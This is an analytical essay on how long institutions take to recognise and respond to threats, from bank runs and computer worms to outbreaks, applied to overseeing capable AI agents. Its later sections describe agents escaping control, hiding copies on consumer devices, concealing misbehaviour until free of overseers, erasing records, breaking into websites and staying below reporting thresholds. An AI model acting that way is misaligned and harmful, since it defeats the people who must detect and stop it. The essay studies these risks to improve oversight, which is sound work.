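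Bank guarantees work differently, by removing depositors' reason to run. In 2023 officials also had a weekend, while the banks were closed, to agree on a guarantee.

Late coordination can succeed if it blocks something the threat still needs and cannot quickly replace. It can also succeed if it slows the spread until each case causes fewer than one new case on average, while many potential victims remain.

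### Why recognition takes so long

The threats that institutions took longest to recognise had warning signs in plain view. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call such a threat a creeping crisis. It builds up over time, is preceded by smaller events that signal it, and gets uneven attention and an inadequate response.

Earlier research offers several explanations for why institutions miss threats. People find it hard to recognise a danger they cannot imagine. In 1940 the Dutch had plenty of intelligence that Germany would invade, but the invasion still shocked them, because Germany had respected their neutrality in the First World War. Warnings can also get lost among other messages, or come from analysts who explain them badly. Many organisations are not set up to look for unfamiliar threats and do not pass information to the units that need it.

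Often nobody is clearly responsible for a creeping crisis, because specialists manage known risks, emergency staff manage open crises, and the threat is not yet clearly one or the other. A politician who takes responsibility for it may also get the blame for earlier neglect.

Treating a symptom can make matters worse by taking attention away from the cause. The central banks' joint lending in December 2007 may have had this effect, because it eased the shortage of cash without addressing the losses behind it. Officials changed their minds only after Lehman's bankruptcy, an example of what political scientists call a focusing event. Boin and colleagues give the example of AIDS, which the Reagan administration began to treat as a full health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

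Conficker partly bears out the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's remark "no solution, no problem". At first researchers shared data privately and "nothing was really that coordinated", according to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*. During December they came to agree that they needed a broader effort. By then they knew from fighting the Srizbi botnet that registering domain names worked as long as there was money to pay for it.

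These ideas fit the cases well, but that may be weak evidence for them, because they offer so many possible reasons for delay that at least one will fit any late response. Boin and colleagues also include lack of attention in their description of a creeping crisis, so finding it in such crises proves little. Their paper proposes research questions but does not test the answers.

Bochner and colleagues collected more systematic evidence by asking officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda what had delayed the response to 41 health events. They sorted the 129 answers by cause. The most common cause of late detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease (12 of the 41 answers on detection). Late notification was most often caused by a failure to report (7 of 32), and late response by a lack of money or other resources (9 of 56). Poor coordination between agencies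 accounted for only six of the 129 answers, and a new or unexpected pathogen for three.

The officials were describing events they had managed, so they may have played down politics and their own mistakes. Most of the diseases were also familiar. Still, their answers suggest that everyday delays have more mundane causes than famous delays do, and that better training in clinics could prevent many of the everyday ones.

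### What shortened the lags

The shortest coordination lags usually occurred where one organisation or person could act alone. GitHub removed infected packages, Anthropic banned accounts and Marcus Hutchins registered a domain name without asking anyone. Knight Capital could also act alone, but it took 45 minutes to disconnect its own system because its staff did not understand what was happening.

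Legal authority also speeds up responses that involve several bodies, as in the weekend rescues of Wachovia in 2008 and SVB's depositors in 2023. China's state-linked domain registry quickly blocked Conficker's names, but some analysts told the Rendon Group that it also took over names that already had owners, without checking them first.

Authority helped much less with recognising threats. SVB's supervisors had legal powers throughout the sixteen months of warnings. No one has authority over every computer. In 2003, Moore and colleagues considered a central body that would install repairs automatically across hundreds of thousands of organisations, and concluded that the necessary trust and coordination did not exist.

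Personal ties appear in fast and slow cases alike, so they cannot explain much of the difference. Trust may be necessary, as Piscitello argues, but it was not enough to make the response to Conficker fast. One source told the Rendon Group that 80–90% of the people who fought Conficker would also appear on the lists for other such efforts. Microsoft released its patch on the last day of a meeting of botnet specialists, who agreed to watch the flaw closely because a worm could exploit it. Researchers still took another 97 days to set up a shared mailing list.

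Tools that are already in place make a bigger difference. New York City's health department uses software that searches laboratory reports for unusual clusters in space and time. *Salmonellosis Outbreak Detected by Automated Spatiotemporal Analysis* describes a 2019 outbreak that the department detected within two days of the third reported case, compared with a median of 13 days for five earlier outbreaks. Staff then inspected a suspected source within two days, compared with a median of 21. This is a single outbreak, and the department may have chosen to describe it because the software had worked. Tools can also give misleading results, as the local Ebola test did in Congo in 2026.

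The harm a false alarm can do helps explain why people wait even when they have the tools and authority to act. An exchange can let a computer pause trading briefly, but GitHub has a person check each detection, and central bankers worried in 2007 that taking too many measures at once would look like panic. Boin and colleagues add that a government may quickly lose the public's trust if it takes drastic measures while the danger is still uncertain.

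Thailand may have the same problem. In *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, half of all events met the full target, but none of the roughly 40 in hotels did. Hotels may hold back reports for fear of losing business, but guests may also fall ill only after they go home, which would delay detection.

The cases are too few to separate these explanations fully. The 2023 bank rescue, for instance, combined legal authority, ready tools and an easily measured loss. But authority and the power to act unilaterally seem to shorten mainly the coordination lag, while good tools and false alarms that do little harm also shorten the lags before it.

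### Does experience help?

Lags usually shrink when the same kind of threat returns. The early lags were shorter for COVID-19 than for SARS, and shorter for the second npm worm of 2025 than for the first. But the npm attacker had also learned, and the second outbreak was much larger.

Larger sets of outbreaks show a similar but uneven improvement. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* reports that the median detection time in Africa fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 in 2019, while the median notification time rose from 1 day to 4. Progress has slowed worldwide. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* found that discovery delay fell by an average of 5.5% a year, compared with the 7.3% an earlier study had found for 1996–2009.

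*An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* provides the best evidence on how familiarity with a disease affects the speed of response. It covers 81 outbreaks in Uganda between 2018 and 2022, and counts a disease as frequent if it had led to more than ten emergency responses in the previous decade. On any given day after detection, an outbreak of a frequent disease was about three times as likely to get a laboratory diagnosis as an outbreak of a rarer one, and more than five times as likely to end. These estimates are rough, and the second could be anywhere from two to 14 times. Outbreaks of frequent diseases were not clearly detected faster.

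Fear of a disease, as well as familiarity with it, seems to affect how fast institutions act. Bochner and colleagues' sample included ten outbreaks of measles, polio and yellow fever, which doctors know well and can prevent with vaccines. None met the full 7-1-7 target, and the early response took a median of 31 days. For haemorrhagic fevers, which are often deadly and include Lassa fever, the median was three days, and six of 11 outbreaks met the target. In Uganda, haemorrhagic fevers were also diagnosed faster than other diseases after detection, though they took longer to detect.

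It is much less clear whether experience helps against a new kind of threat. The Ugandan study concludes that the response was slowest for unknown or new diseases, but each of its statistical models included at most two outbreaks of unknown disease. One official gave a more telling example. In 2022 Uganda took a month to set up testing for mpox, even though it was already a known international emergency.

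Work done against one threat helps against a later one when the two have something in common. Moore and colleagues report that on 4 August 2001 an unrelated worm, CodeRedII, began to exploit the same flaw as Code Red. Anyone who had installed the patch because of Code Red was safe from both. By contrast, ICANN's new procedure for waiving fees helps only against threats that use domain names, and Conficker itself already had another route. Several members of the working group warned that the next threat would be different and would need a different group.

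A large emergency can also slow the response to other threats. Uganda responded much more slowly to other outbreaks in 2020 and 2022 than in 2018, possibly because staff and money had gone to COVID-19.

### What the table leaves out

Most of the cases in the table became famous because something went badly wrong, so their delays are longer than usual. In Thailand's 1,435 mostly routine events, the median time was less than a day each for detection and notification, and two days for the response. The table also omits worms that didn't spread far. Moore and colleagues name three from the years between Morris and Code Red: WANK, Ramen and Lion. Defenders may have dealt with them well, or the worms may have been bad at spreading.

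The comparison also omits failures that nobody discovered, especially among hidden threats. Poor records exclude more cases. The Ugandan study left out 36% of the outbreaks that met its criteria because documents were missing, and health offices that lose their records may well be slower at other tasks.

Hindsight affects the dates as well. Microsoft's alert of 22 November 2008 can count as recognition of Conficker partly because we now know how large the worm became. At the time it was one security alert among many. Sources also disagree about when Harvard's famous warning about the Morris worm was sent. Moore and colleagues give 00:34, while the chronology from the meeting six days after the outbreak gives 03:34. Pacific and Eastern time are also three hours apart, so somebody probably mixed up the time zones.

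An error of three hours matters for Morris, where the response took about two days, but not for the 2007 crisis. The explanations for the lags are less certain than the large differences between the lags. To find out whether personal ties or legal authority speed up a response, researchers would need data on threats stopped so early that nobody wrote about them.

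## What the lags imply for overseeing capable AI agents

Much oversight of AI begins only after something has gone wrong. Somebody notices an incident and reports it, and companies or governments then decide what to do. The delays in earlier emergencies suggest that this may be too slow for capable agents. The argument has four steps:

1. Separate institutions usually need days to months to notice a new threat, accept that it is serious and act together.
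2. Capable agents can act, and change their methods, faster than that.
3. Some of the harm they could do in the meantime would be irreversible, or would put them out of reach.
4. Oversight therefore has to work before an incident, or trigger without waiting for people to agree.

### How far the argument holds

The claim about institutions fits most of the earlier cases, but an organisation that can act alone is often much faster. GitHub stopped the first npm worm within about a day of the public warning. Most commercial agents run in data centres that their developer owns or rents, so the developer could stop them at least as quickly once it knew about a problem. Detecting a problem may take much longer. OpenAI's agents were active for about six months before outsiders described in detail the agents' attempts to break into websites.

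Agents can act faster than committees can meet. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude could get into a network and sort the stolen data within half a day. Agents do not yet spread especially fast, since the Toronto worm took over only about three machines a day. The bigger change is how quickly they adapt. Conficker's author needed days or weeks to write a new version, but the Toronto worm could try another attack as soon as one failed. If an agent gets around each block in an hour and defenders need a day to set up the next one, defenders have a working block only 4% of the time.

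Late responses have worked when a threat still needed something that defenders could block, but they cannot undo some harms, such as the publication of secrets. In a study for the think tank RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Late responses are therefore least likely to help when the harm is irreversible or the agent no longer depends on anything its overseers control. For ordinary misbehaviour by an agent in its developer's data centre, acting afterwards may be enough.

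### Cutting off computers and accounts

One objection is that agents need processors, electricity and usually an account with a provider, and people can cut off all of these. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases an emergency plan on this dependence. The plan targets the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies that an AI system would need to operate worldwide.

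The objection is persuasive for agents on their developer's computers, but weaker for open-weight models on other people's machines and for agents that use stolen accounts. Gruetzemacher accepts that a sophisticated system might spread to consumer devices that authorities cannot easily reach, and describes how it could survive a shutdown there by hiding pieces of itself on many devices. A small program hidden with them would follow the news and restart the system when officials relaxed their measures. This is speculative, and such a scattered system would run very slowly. But Conficker's author also seems to have followed the defenders' work closely.

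A capable agent that escapes is easiest to cut off at the start, when it may still depend for a short period on computers that somebody can identify. Nobody knows how long that period would last, but a detection lag like those at SolarWinds and Binance could easily outlast it.

### The case against "machine speed"

Defenders can also use AI to watch for intruders day and night. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, thinks people overrate both the AI threat and this defence. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), he points out that Slammer and WannaCry spread far faster than any attack by a language model, and that language models are slow compared with ordinary code.

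Hutchins also cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike. In 2025 intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another or gain higher privileges, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The time intruders need had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT appeared. But an alert may pass through several teams, and the repair can take days. If a repair takes 30 minutes, the average attacker will get that far before it is finished, even if an AI system reads the alert in milliseconds. A defending AI also has a harder job than an attacking one, because it must read far more data and avoid disrupting legitimate work.

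He recommends preparing the network before an attack. Companies should store passwords where intruders cannot reach them and stop employees' computers from connecting to one another needlessly. When a type of alarm is rarely false, software should immediately isolate the machine and lock the account, because those steps are easy to reverse if the alarm was wrong, but a ransomware attack cannot be undone.

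Hutchins is right that speed is not new, and his account of slow repairs supports the first step of the argument. But some of his evidence about AI attackers was out of date within three months. He noted that Claude Mythos Preview had failed in seven of ten attempts on an undefended test network, and estimated that each success cost $8,000–42,000, enough to hire several human hackers. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over a much better protected network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. Hutchins says few criminals use AI for such attacks, which may still be true but could change quickly at this price.

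His advice still stands, since a password that an intruder cannot reach is as safe from an AI agent as from a person. But a company's own agents may already have wide permissions and not need to steal a password, so the company also has to limit what they can do from the start.

### Would early failures serve as warnings?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of the most capable AI, doubt that small failures will alert institutions in time to prepare for larger ones. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that the signs will be ambiguous. AI systems have already tried to escape, but only occasionally and in artificial tests, so people found reasons to dismiss these attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each slightly more serious attempt to seem like nothing new.

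Yudkowsky and Soares also think that any clear disaster would come from a fairly weak system, because a far more capable one would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it. The public might then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies could argue that they needed to build better AI for defence. Even a huge shock may change little, as when COVID-19 did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak.

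Past cases support the view that ambiguous warnings are easy to play down. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had sixteen months of written warnings and treated them as routine. The reports about OpenAI's agents in September 2026 were also easy to play down because most of the data was public.

Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic about shocks. SARS led governments to rewrite the International Health Regulations, and the flash crash produced a new trading rule within five weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the opportunity to do so, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A shock seems to help mainly those who have a plan ready, which is why the pair want people to prepare now.

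They add that AI developers cannot learn from failures as engineers do. NASA traced the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 to its probable causes, but nobody can yet explain in such detail why a model misbehaved. This is a serious problem for repairing a model but matters less for stopping one. In 2010, the futures exchange could pause trading without knowing why prices were falling.

### Like Slammer or like SolarWinds?

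A misbehaving agent could be fast and visible, like the Slammer worm, or slow and hidden, like the SolarWinds spies. An agent that can predict how its overseers would react has a good reason to hide its misbehaviour until it no longer needs their tolerance. Some of OpenAI's agents apparently erased records of what they had done, even though they were only fetching data.

Accidents are more likely to resemble Slammer or the flash crash. Many agents reacting to one another could start a runaway process, and people would probably notice it quickly because no one would be trying to conceal it. But Gruetzemacher also considers an accident that takes years, in which people come to rely on AI for so much that they lose the skills to take back control.

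An attack can also be slow at first and then fast. At Binance, the intruders spent months getting into position and then took the money within hours. Such attacks may be the hardest to stop, because defenders see little of the preparation and then have almost no time to respond.

Automatic halts suit fast threats, but hidden ones never trigger them. To find a hidden agent, defenders need records that it cannot alter, and people or programs that constantly search those records. They also need someone to follow up small oddities, as FireEye did with the second phone. Money spent on one kind of defence therefore does little against the other kind of threat. Fixed limits on what an agent may spend, copy or control are an exception, because they reduce the damage in the fast phase even if nobody noticed the preparation.

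### Automatic halts and graded emergency measures

Gruetzemacher's plan treats accidents and adversaries differently. Accidents call for circuit breakers that trigger automatically and reset quickly. Against an AI system that resists control, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The plan has three levels of severity:

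| Level | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic off switches, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation, defensive AI |
| 1: restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, divided national networks | Closed networks and data centres, international response |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Power and production off, despite catastrophic damage |

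The measured lags are less of a problem for the automatic measures, which don't need anyone to recognise a threat or coordinate a response at the time. Gruetzemacher thinks these measures are possible now with little political difficulty. That is plausible within one company. A shared circuit breaker for rival companies in several countries would be much harder to arrange than the trading pause of 2010, which involved only a few exchanges under one regulator.

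The steps against an adversary depend on people recognising what they face, and in several of the earlier cases recognition took longer than coordination. Officials would first have to decide whether an incident was an accident or an attack, but Gruetzemacher's plan does not cover detection or verification. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some incidents may move faster than human decisions, and that officials may be unable to quickly reach the extremely high confidence the plan requires before the most drastic shutdown.

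Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes setting such thresholds in advance, based on what a model can do, and planning the measures that would follow. It also reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Agreeing on thresholds beforehand would save time, but a capable adversary that knew them could stay just below them.

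*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, considers three responses to such a system once it has spread around the world: a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a huge area; a shutdown of the global Internet; and specialised AI tools. In principle, one government could use them quickly without asking others. That would remove the coordination lag, but the pulse and the Internet shutdown would do enormous harm to bystanders.

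The AI tools might do less damage, but they are hypothetical. One would hunt down the rogue system, and Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably need to be as unrestricted as its target. Another would spread through computers and compete with the rogue system for processing power, though Vermeer is unsure that it could do so effectively.

### What a reporting deadline permits

Governments have done more on incident reporting than on any other part of this field. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (March 2025), Ortega proposed that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. Ortega modelled the idea on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

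California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters (2025). New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The deadlines below come from the California statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Usual deadline | Clock starts | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
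|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | 24 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours |
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | Discovery of the incident | 24 hours |

Illinois has also passed a law on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union has a code of practice for AI developers that addresses loss of control.

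New York's wording improves on California's in one respect, because a developer cannot postpone the deadline by putting off a formal decision that an incident has occurred. This puts some limit on the recognition lag, but none of the deadlines limits the detection lag. If New York's deadline had applied to an intrusion like SolarWinds, a report filed nine months and three days after the first working malicious code could still have been on time.

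A worked example shows what the deadlines permit. Suppose a developer discovers 1,000 copies of its agent running on captured devices outside its control. The number of copies doubles every three days, roughly the speed that Zhou and Freeman expect of an early AI worm. By the deadline for reporting, the number would be:

| Deadline | Doubling every three days | Doubling every day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,260 | 2,000 |
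| 72 hours | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 15 days | 32,000 | 33 million |

At the slower growth rate, a 72-hour reporting deadline is tolerable, but a 15-day deadline allows serious harm. At the faster rate, a 15-day deadline allows an outbreak larger than Conficker's. The population reaches these sizes by the time the government first hears of the problem. If officials then need ten days to organise a response, the slower-growing population increases another tenfold.

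Earlier detection can help about as much as a shorter deadline. At the slower rate, finding the agent at 100 copies instead of 1,000 would gain ten days, nearly as much as cutting the deadline from 15 days to three.

Many incidents may never meet the definition. New York's law covers four situations:

- loss of control that kills or injures someone;
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) that has the same result;
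- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI probably would not have had to report its agents' break-ins under this wording, because there were no known injuries and most of the data was public. Erasing records might count as deception, but only if the agents were deceiving OpenAI and the behaviour showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

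Ortega's definition is much broader. Before releasing a system, a developer would write down its case that the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would be an incident. If the developer had claimed that its agents do not attack websites, it would have to report the first attempt. This would catch far more early signs, but also produce more reports for officials to read.

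New York's law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The nine-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's device tests almost certainly falls below that threshold. If somebody else turns an open-weight model into a worm, the model's developer may not know about it and so may have nothing to report.

California's first annual summary of incidents, which will contain anonymous totals, is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Both states' reporting forms must include the date of the incident, but the laws do not require the date of discovery. Adding it would let officials calculate detection lags.

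### Exercises and standing contacts

Incident reports are of little use unless somebody can act on them. New York's AI oversight office had just made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Under the law's reporting rules, the office can review reports and pass them to other agencies, but it cannot halt a model.

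Exercises can prepare people to act. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND ran four times. Participants played senior US national security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country, discuss their options and recommend a response.

Such practice might have prevented the British health service's confusion over who was in charge during WannaCry. Exercises probably help less with recognising a threat, because participants already know that they are in an emergency. An exercise that hid the first signs among weeks of routine reports would test recognition, which is the slower part of the response.

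Contact lists take little effort to make and save time. Some of ICANN's were wrong when it needed them to respond to the Conficker worm. New York will require each large AI developer to name three contacts. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends emergency protocols that international bodies can activate without waiting for governments to agree. It suggests extending the protocols of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to cover shocks involving AI.

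Few countries have such arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. At most seven had reasonably stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and the report also found marked gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. In a survey of more than 20 specialists for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), incident response plans ranked third for cost-effectiveness and incident sharing ranked second for importance.

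### Buying time with staged release

A developer can also release a model to defenders first, giving them time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

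The safeguards may extend the head start, but only until somebody publishes an open-weight model equally good at hacking. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would appear by about November 2026. An open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would follow around the middle of 2027, and no provider could switch it off.

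Six or seven months is long compared with many lags in earlier cases. The group that fought Conficker formed in less than half that time, and many Windows users install patches within a week. But npm needed longer to change its publishing rules, and some factories still run computers too old to protect. Staged release therefore helps most where one company can fix a flaw and send the repair to everyone automatically. It does much less for hospitals and factories that patch slowly, and may leave them worse off for a while, because attackers can learn where to look from each published repair.

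The time is also useful only if no other developer releases something similar sooner and nobody steals the model. Meanwhile, one company decides who gets the early protection.

### Wrongful shutdown and emergency power

Shutting down AI systems can itself do great harm. During WannaCry, some uninfected English health trusts disrupted their own services by switching off their systems. Gruetzemacher expects the most drastic shutdown to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

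A simple rule shows why the measures need to be graded. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that a shutdown would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Shutting down is worthwhile if

*p* > *C*/*H*

If pausing one agent costs $1,000 and could prevent $1 million in damage, a 0.1% chance of that damage is enough to justify the pause. If a shutdown would do half as much harm as the threat, officials need to be more than 50% sure the threat is real, and gathering that much evidence takes time. The most damaging measures will therefore also be the slowest, unless officials use them on weak evidence.

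Lowering *C* would shorten the delay. Gruetzemacher recommends food reserves, backup power and safer supplies of medicine, partly because officials who know a shutdown is survivable are more likely to order one in time. Measures that are easy to undo, such as pausing an agent while saving its work, have the same advantage on a smaller scale.

Emergency powers can also be abused. A government that can switch off data centres or divide the national network could use that power against critics or a rival's business, most easily when people are frightened. Even an honest authority can be careless, as some analysts thought China's domain registry was when it blocked Conficker's domain names.

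The switch would also attract attackers. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect a system if anyone tampers with them, so that a rogue AI cannot disable them. But a saboteur could then shut down a hospital's AI systems by tampering with the breaker. Spangler reports that New York's governor has said the state could require a "kill switch". Any such rule would need to specify who can use the switch, on what evidence and for how long. A shutdown order that lapsed after a few days unless a court renewed it would limit abuse without slowing the first response.
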